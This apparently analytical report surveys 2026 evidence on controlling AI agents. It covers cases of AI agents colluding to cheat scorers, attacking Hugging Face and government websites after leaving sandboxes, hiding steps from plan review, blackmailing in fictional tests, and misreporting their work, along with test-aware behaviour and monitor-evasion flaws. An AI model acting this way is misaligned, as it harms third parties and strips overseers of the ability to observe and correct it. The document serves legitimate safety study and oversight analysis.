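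The difference between 7% and 94% is the most important finding for a company deciding whether to release a model. The model, the rule and the kind of task were the same, so the company could test an agent alone, get a tolerable result, and then use it in a team, where that result no longer applied.

### Training data that passes inspection

Developers screen their training data for bad examples to help prevent misbehaviour. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a screen similar to the one Anthropic uses on its own training data. They told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against the screen. Given enough attempts, the Claude model succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

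Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately made the contest one-sided. The screen is also just one of several defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. The experiment is good evidence that harmless-looking data can teach harmful behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often that happens by accident. Even when an inspection of the data finds nothing wrong, it can't replace tests of the finished model.

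### Evidence that training can fix bad behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to the email of a fictional company. The messages indicated that the company would soon shut the model down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the model tried deception or blackmail in up to 96% of the relevant scenarios. Anthropic says it has since removed the behaviour completely from newer models.

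Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes did such things in these fictional dilemmas. Anthropic found that showing Claude examples of good conduct was not enough, and that training it to understand why blackmail is wrong worked better. This matters because a model that has only memorised the right answer to one dilemma may fail the next one.

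A fall from as much as 96% to zero is a large effect, and critics who say that alignment methods do not work need to account for it. But the evidence is weaker because Anthropic knew exactly which behaviour it wanted to remove and did the testing itself. This kind of training cannot remove a fault that nobody has found yet.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents as researchers to try to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent took one failure, read the literature, proposed a way to train it out, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and tried again. Chen and colleagues then checked the best methods on a held-back test. The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted.

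The fuller paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reports that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model on the ten failures. Published recipes for aligning open models use hundreds or thousands of times as much data at that stage. If this result holds up, repairing a failure that researchers can measure may take fairly little training data.

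Anthropic acknowledges that the tests only approximate real misbehaviour and that the extra training may have damaged abilities nobody measured. Nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is an important omission because models tend to pick up cheating during reinforcement learning. Some of the automated researchers also cheated by resubmitting unchanged methods in the hope of a lucky score, writing training data that imitated the benchmark, and hiding rule-breaking steps from the automatic review of their plans.

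In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in that exercise. A model that then cheats is still following instructions, so rewarding it doesn't teach it to disobey. Rogero reports that this worked better than ordinary training on human feedback, which had removed bad behaviour from casual chats but not from complex tasks. He adds that researchers have found gaps in the method and don't fully understand why it works.

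The most hopeful argument is that good behaviour in some situations might spread to others. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became nasty in general. It suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. If one bad habit can corrupt a model's whole character, a few good ones might improve it, and developers would not have to foresee every situation. Evans considers today's useful chatbots a success for existing methods, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him. He also thinks that future models, which people will trust with more important decisions, will need to be far more reliable.

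Evans's own research includes an example of a failure that a user would hardly notice. When people asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic. It did not do this if they mentioned Google or OpenAI instead. No rule forbade the answer and nothing crashed, so customer complaints would probably never have exposed it.

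Present methods are therefore better than their harshest critics say, at least at preventing failures that someone has noticed and can measure. The evidence that they prevent failures nobody has looked for is much weaker.

### When a model notices the test

All these experiments depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, undermines that assumption. Rogero describes how Claude Opus 4.6, while answering questions from a web-browsing benchmark, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was and searched for the answers. It found and decoded them twice and failed in sixteen other attempts.

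Evaluation awareness can make a model look better than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognises 80% of test scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but cheats in 5% of the scenarios it takes to be real. Its measured cheating rate would be 1%, but customers would experience 5%.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The model may treat the test as a game or a story, in which blackmailing a fictional executive hurts nobody. Suppose that the model again recognises 80% of the scenarios, cheats in 10% of those, and never cheats when it thinks the situation is real. Its measured cheating rate is 8%, but its customers will encounter no cheating. An evaluator who sees only the measured rate can't tell whether it is too high, too low or correct.

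Astral Codex Ten also recounts an experiment in which something like this second case happened. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude, called "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them flawed in ways that encouraged cheating. It cheated readily on graded tasks. On tasks unrelated to grading, it was no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that they would grade it and making the grader clearly visible.

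Bad behaviour in an obvious test is a concern even if the model is play-acting, because a model that misbehaves only in simulations must be able to reliably tell when it is in one to be safe. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes a Claude model that repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation while it was acting on real systems.

Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, or study real use as Transluce did. Real sessions remove most of the problem, but they are available only after people start using a model, and serious failures may be extremely rare. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to identify four security tests in which its models had reached the open internet, or about one per 120 million transcripts.

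Small tests are unlikely to catch rare failures. An evaluator who runs a model 10,000 times and sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. So a million runs could still produce up to about 300 failures.

### Plotting control over time

The Epoch index tracks capability over time, but control has no equivalent measure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' practices, such as whether their safety frameworks contain numerical thresholds and provide for independent audits, so a company could improve its grade while its models became harder to direct.

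*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing a trend. The study analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and counted a breakdown whenever a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns per user message fell by about 0.12, based on the slope of the study's fitted line.

The fall in breakdowns may partly reflect a change in the tools developers used rather than better control of the models. Agents inside a code editor produced 0.132 breakdowns per message, while agents run from a command line produced 0.051, and command-line sessions appear mostly late in the data. A complete switch from the editor to the command line would lower the rate by 0.08, about two-thirds of the fall, even if no model had improved. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate such changes from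 improvements in the models. Their method also misses every mistake that a developer fixed without complaining.

The kinds of breakdown also changed, with faulty code making up a shrinking share and cases where agents broke instructions or falsely reported success making up a growing one. Because the total number of breakdowns fell, those cases may not have become more common. Still, their growing share suggests that agents are improving faster at programming than at obeying and reporting honestly, which is the comparison a chart of capability against control should show.

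Controlled tests also disagree on whether more capable models cheat more or less. Rogero compares three of them. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, the set of faulty problems that Vaid used, found the same pattern, except for Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, found that more capable models cheat less.

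A better series would run old and new models through the same set of scenarios. Gray Swan's tracker could become this if the company keeps its scenarios constant and retests earlier models before their makers retire them. It would also have to keep some scenarios secret, because a developer under commercial pressure could deliberately write training data to resemble them. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did this with their benchmark when nobody had asked them to.

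Evaluators would need many more runs to compare models as the models improved. To have an 80% chance of telling a cheating rate of 50.9% from one of 62.8%, by the usual standard of statistical significance, an evaluator needs about 270 runs of each model. Telling 0.8% from 0.4% takes about 5,800. Outside testers can seldom do that many before a release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they are short of time and often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use.

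Once the best models rarely cheat in the existing scenarios, evaluators have to write more tempting ones, just as Epoch has to find harder tests. Each new set must include some of the old scenarios, so that evaluators don't mistake a rise in cheating caused by stronger temptations for a decline in the models' behavior.

A lower rate might not mean less danger. If cheating fell from 4% of runs to 1% while the number of runs grew tenfold, there would be two and a half times as many cheats. A more capable agent can also do more damage each time. The series would therefore have to record how serious each failure was and include agents working in teams, since Vaid's results for a lone agent and a group differ so much.

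All of this would still cover only people's ability to direct models, not their ability to observe, stop or correct them. Evaluators could test observation by planting known misbehaviour in a model's work and measuring how much of it the monitors catch. They would need to repeat this test because some training teaches models to hide the signs that monitors look for. Companies could publish how long it takes to halt every copy of an agent, as OpenAI did when it reported 35 seconds. They could also test whether a repair, such as the one for blackmail, still holds after months of further training.

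## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' computers without permission. The agents were doing routine training tasks or tests, and nobody had planned the intrusions as experiments. The incidents show how long people took to notice and stop a misbehaving agent, which tests of cheating seldom measure.

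### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it never intended to release. It used ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must write a working attack on a practice program using a particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied on a sandbox to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

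Some of the tasks mistakenly had no solution, and many agents that got them looked for ways to cheat. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

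Within hours of finding each other, the agents could produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers they had got by cheating. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention, because a company that thought its agents were trying to get the answers might only guard the answers better, which would not have stopped agents that already had them.

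Better instructions might not have stopped the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the other agents cheat. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly took part.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the machines behind Hugging Face's live service, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused a customer's account at another company and broke into OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

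OpenAI's report shows that the company had several chances to step in sooner:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent in training using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; the on-call team advises that there is no need to stop it |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service; they take it offline and make repairs |
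| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A third alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and stops the test |
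| 23 July | OpenAI reports the research model's family shut down, but finds one more version and shuts it down on 29 July |

OpenAI did not stop the attack, which had died down a week before the company understood what had happened. Wijk and colleagues say it died down because many agents reached the end of their runs and because the attack turned up little of use.

The alerts of 27 June and 5 July are more worrying than a total failure of monitoring would have been. The alarms worked and people investigated, but OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for responding did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages. Better alarms would not have fixed that. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI admitted some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

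The outside investigation covered only the agents' behaviour during roughly one week, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the investigation did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, the extent of the break-in or the planned repairs. Information about the dates and the damage therefore comes largely from OpenAI, although Hugging Face was able to compare its evidence with OpenAI's.

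### Two and a half hours to stop one agent

On 18 August OpenAI announced tighter sandboxes and better monitoring. On 20 September another agent reached the internet.

An AI agent in training was asked to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, without internet access. When its search tools turned up nothing useful, it tested the limits of its network access and found a gap that let it send questions to a public chatbot. According to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), it first asked for the capital of France as a trial, then sent 18 more requests. Nobody has reported any damage.

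The chatbot's first reply arrived at 9:50. OpenAI's monitoring system raised its highest alert within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer saw it three minutes later, at 10:05. An automatic brake should have ended the run by then, but it failed. OpenAI said the failure left staff confused about whether they needed to stop the run. Someone ended it by hand at 12:34, about two and a half hours after the reviewer saw the alert.

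OpenAI gives a figure of 35 seconds for its Control Room, which halts research jobs, but that figure counts only from when somebody gives the instruction. In September, nearly all the delay came earlier, while people worked out what the alert meant and whose job it was to act.

A delay of two and a half hours was harmless here because it involved only one agent asking a chatbot for help. In July, the agents on the message board sent an average of about 14,000 messages and files a day, or nearly 1,500 in the same amount of time. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message.

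OpenAI had allowed the training based on a safety case, a written argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. According to NDTV Profit, the safety case assumed that the agent had no route to the internet and that OpenAI's monitors would catch it if it found one. The first assumption was false. The monitors did catch this agent, but Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found similar cases that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. In some, an agent had contacted an outside service but failed to get the information it was seeking, and the company's review process had treated that failure as evidence that the agent had never gained outside access.

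OpenAI closed the gap in two independent ways, either of which would be enough. It also set AI agents to attack its training environments, and they found other weaknesses in almost every remaining service with an outside connection, Business Standard reported in October. These results suggest that the September gap was one of many. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and has since resumed training its most advanced models without internet access.

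### Government websites and a quiet wiki

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in ways nobody had asked for. One group of agents collected public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it on another website. Agents also used login details they found online to access public data from the Census Bureau.

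Transluce found a third case, in which agents that seemed to come from OpenAI tried a simple attack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attack failed, and Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that the department found no effect on its website or databases. OpenAI said it was still investigating.

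These cases were less serious than the July attack. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, points out that OpenAI had given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped, and that they reached no restricted information. An agent that copies public data to the wrong place has misbehaved roughly as a careless employee might.

OpenAI found out only afterwards, while reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face attack. Outside researchers told Huo that the company could have caught such incidents much sooner by watching its agents more closely.

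In a similar case in Australia, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into a government health services portal without authorisation on 18 June and opened both public and private files. Australian officials said it had not reached anyone's personal data. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered the access 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September.

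People outside the company sometimes noticed first. In May, OpenAI agents began posting on a little-used German wiki that anyone could edit. Willison, a blogger who retold the episode, writes that a volunteer moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, the agents created backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst in early July.

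Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had published it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be written up in research publications. This is believable, and it may also explain why nobody stopped the tests in June, since staff have less reason to hurry if they see a misbehaving agent as an interesting finding rather than a break-in.

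### Anthropic's security tests

OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

All three incidents happened in hacking tests run by Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. That was untrue, because a mistake in the setup had left the machines connected. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes what each model did:

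- **Claude Opus 4.7** had to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and it took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public site where programmers download code. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model had considered that this might be a real attack, then talked itself out of the idea, partly because the date of 2026 looked made up.
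- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a real application. It then recognised that the application had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

These agents had a much better excuse than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because their job was to hack and the people in charge had told them that nothing around them was real. On one reading, the models followed their instructions and the humans made the mistake. Mythos 5's behavior weakens that reading, because it noticed evidence that its environment might be real and explained it away. The third model showed that a better response was possible.

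Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online, although the earliest incident dated from April. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three victims had not noticed either. The research model itself made the only timely stop. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

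Anthropic has since built a monitor that can alert a person and block an agent's attempt to leave its test environment. It also requires outside testers to use sealed sandboxes and watch them continuously, according to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*.

### Why caution about releases did not help

In all these cases the agents caused trouble during training, testing, or research tasks inside the company, when a decision about whether to sell a model does not apply. The clearest example is the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face and accounted for about 95% of the activity in it. OpenAI never meant to release that model, which is the most cautious choice a company can make about release.

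GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other 5%. OpenAI made Sol available to everyone on 9 July, the day after agents set up the message board and two days before they broke into Hugging Face. The takeover of OpenAI's internal software service came before the release, and staff had traced activity on that service to ExploitGym in June.

Some of Anthropic's models were also already on sale, including Opus 4.7, released in April. The common factor in the incidents is therefore the setting, in which the companies had removed the usual safeguards and relied on the sandbox to contain the models.

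Company caution can create its own risk. A firm that wants to make responsible release decisions has to find out how well its models can hack, and it does that by asking them to hack with the safeguards off. A careless firm could avoid this risk by skipping the test, but it would then sell its models without knowing what they could do. The sensible course is to keep testing and to treat the tests as dangerous work. Monitoring need not distort the results, because a system that only alerts a person to hacking would not lower a model's score as one that blocks hacking would.

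### The more reassuring reading

A defender of the companies could interpret the same incidents differently, arguing that monitoring raised alarms, the damage was small, and the companies admitted the faults and fixed them. Each of these points has some merit.

The best evidence for the defence is how much faster OpenAI noticed in September:

| Incident | Time until the company noticed | How it ended | Known harm |
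|---|---|---|---|
| Australian health portal, June | 54 days | Over long before OpenAI noticed | Agent opened some private files |
| Hugging Face, July | 9 days from the start of the break-in | Had died down a week earlier | Four private code collections taken; Hugging Face had to rebuild its defences |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Up to about three months | Over before the review, one by the model's own choice | Several hundred database rows reached; 15 systems ran malicious code |
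| Training run, September | Under 15 minutes | Staff stopped it about two and a half hours later | None reported |

Going from weeks to minutes is a large improvement in people's ability to observe a model. The comparison may exaggerate the change, since the September figure comes from one agent that the system caught, and OpenAI's later review found others that had been underrated. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, adds that Transluce had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about it.

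The damage was small for break-ins of this kind, and no one is known to have been hurt. This was partly because of what the agents happened to be trying to do. The ones at Hugging Face were trying to find out how a test was scored, and they stopped when they couldn't. Nobody had limited them to harmless aims. An agent with the same access and a task that rewarded deleting data could have done much more harm before anyone at OpenAI connected it to the victim.

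Both companies argue that their customers were never exposed to this behaviour. OpenAI reran the test with the setup that ChatGPT uses and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. The companies tested their own products after they knew what to look for, but a 100-fold fall is large enough to support the claim that the products are safer than the models inside them. These safeguards did not protect Hugging Face, which was not a customer.

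The record on disclosure is mixed. OpenAI went public the day after it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and it gave outside investigators more than a thousand unedited transcripts. Anthropic searched its records without waiting to be accused. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, Reuters broke the story of the wiki, and *The New York Times* reported on the government website incidents as OpenAI was disclosing them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Huo noted that OpenAI promised to publish examples of major misbehaviour, which suggests it may not publish every case.

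OpenAI's August improvements did not prevent the September escape, but they probably helped the company catch it.

### What a list of incidents cannot count

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen, and hundreds of agents in separate sandboxes did find each other and cooperate on an attack. A case with good timestamps also shows how fast people responded that day.

Case reports are a poor guide to how often agents exceed their instructions. The reports clustered after July, but several described older incidents that companies found because they had started looking. More reports in the autumn therefore do not prove that agents were behaving worse.

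Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. That is roughly 2,500 times the rate in its later search of 481 million transcripts, mainly because the later search covered a much larger and more ordinary collection. Neither search shows how a model would behave the next time somebody leaves a test machine connected by mistake.

Incidents that nobody noticed are even harder to count, but two independent searches can give a rough estimate. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. In a made-up example, a company's own review finds 40 incidents and an outside group finds 10, 4 of which the company also found. The company has then found 40% of the outside group's incidents. If it also found 40% of all incidents, the total is about 100, and both searches missed 54 of them. The true total would probably be higher, because conspicuous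 incidents are likely to turn up in both searches, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

Transluce's work on government websites begins such a second search, but OpenAI can't confirm all of its findings, and some of the activity may come from other companies' agents. METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. With complete logs, outsiders could check their own findings.

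### Courts and regulators

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, calling the attack on Hugging Face a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The dates in OpenAI's report are likely to matter. The state can point out that the company knew in June that agents in this test were sending each other messages, and let the test continue. OpenAI can answer that it fixed the flaw it had found in July before resuming the test, and that the agents then used a different, previously unknown flaw.

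In Europe, the dispute is about whether the law applies. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

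Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that a company does before it puts a model on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A company could say that its tests were in a sandbox and that the escape was an accident. The Commission could reply that the agents' victims were real. The exemption also seems less likely to cover Opus 4.7, which was on the market well before Anthropic's review, than a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. If it does cover that research model, the Act would be weakest for models that companies don't release.

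The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would also require them to report certain serious events, but only those that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill, but OpenAI might not have had to report that attack because it grew out of a structured test.

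## Company records of delays, promises and safety spending

With the law unsettled, companies made most of the decisions to slow down in 2026 themselves. They usually announced a reason and a date, but said less about what they kept doing during the delay or what had changed when they resumed.

### What stopped and what carried on

OpenAI set an early precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs. It held back the full model for almost nine months because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, and it published smaller versions in stages while it watched for abuse. The table lists that decision alongside the main ones of 2026.

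| Decision | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Length | What had changed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 (OpenAI) | Release of the full model | Release of smaller versions | Misuse, such as fake news | Almost nine months | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 (Anthropic) | General release | Use by staff and chosen organisations | Misuse for hacking | About two months, until a public model of the same class | New safeguards pass some requests to an older model |
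| Reinforcement learning pause, summer 2026 (OpenAI) | This training for the newest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training, other research, products | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Stronger sandboxes, wider monitoring, more alignment training |
| Training pause, September 2026 (OpenAI) | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | Product releases | An agent in training had reached the internet | 11 days | No internet access; repairs to newly found flaws |
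| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 (OpenAI) | Release of this model | Work on its base model | It exceeded its authority and misreported its work | Permanent; GPT-6.2 Astra followed after 50 days | Most alignment scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's |
| Release hold, disclosed 30 November 2026 (Anthropic) | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Misuse filters below Anthropic's standard | No end date | Still in force |
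| Pretraining delay, November 2026 (Anthropic) | Start of pretraining for the next model | Work on existing models | Time for safety work; no incident | At least six weeks | Still in force |
| Waiting period, announced 30 November 2026 (Anthropic) | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | Its use in safety research | Slowing self-improvement | 14 days per model | No change required |

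None of these decisions took an existing product off the market. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's September training pause was under way at the time.

Several of the decisions were about misuse by people. Anthropic held back new models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that spot dangerous requests, had not reached the standard it wanted, according to a passage from Amodei's essay in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. This delay is weak evidence about whether the models obey. In the same passage, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it kept testing and strengthened its monitoring,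 which is more relevant to control.

Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pretraining, which the company moved from November to January, though Johnson presents it as a delay to a model's release. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no security incident prompted the move.

Some restrictions ended only in part. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Claude Fable 5, released in June, as the first public model of the Mythos class. But Anthropic still reserved Mythos 5.1 for chosen organisations in September, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI also opened GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. A limited release can serve a company's business as well as safety. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of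 AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon in October, but the table does not include this because the reason may have been unrelated to safety.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" hacking rating for Astra. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Its safety framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so OpenAI kept its promise, and did so quickly. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading laboratory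 slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

The framework had been less useful in July. Its rule about safeguards during development did not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had rated the model only "High". OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI restarted its research jobs one at a time as each met the new rules, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

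OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the date the company restarted its largest run. GPT-6 Astra came out six days later. The run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back slowed some of OpenAI's later progress but did not by itself delay that release.

OpenAI also published evidence that the time had helped. It built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and added honeypots, which are tempting targets that a model should leave alone. Sol, without the safeguards on OpenAI's products, tried to reach them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

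That is a large improvement on a failure that OpenAI knew well. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested something else and got less reassuring results. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Both results can be correct, since a model can learn to leave one kind of target alone and still attack another.

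The September pause came after a training agent escaped to a public chatbot. OpenAI had said in August that after a highest-priority alert, its teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 20 September its staff failed to follow this sensible rule, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer saw such an alert.

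OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, once it had fixed the flaws that its own attacking agents had found. In a statement carried by ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found more flaws, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

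Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Epoch's capability index has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so an 11-day pause would forgo about 0.4 points of progress (14 × 11/365). The actual loss could be larger, because engineers had to rebuild systems as well as wait. Altman and Brockman also had a reason to stress the loss, because they were arguing for shared standards. Even so, a company that cared only about its competitive position would have kept training.

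### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authority and telling users what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

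The fault seems to have come with an improvement. Mint reports that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets hard. Training that rewards an agent for finishing will discourage it from giving up, but can also discourage it from stopping to ask permission, because that too leaves the job unfinished.

OpenAI may have had other motives for the announcement. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. But a company that only wanted to look careful would be unlikely to say that its best agent misreports its own work. The timing was also bad for sales, since Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI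 Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*).

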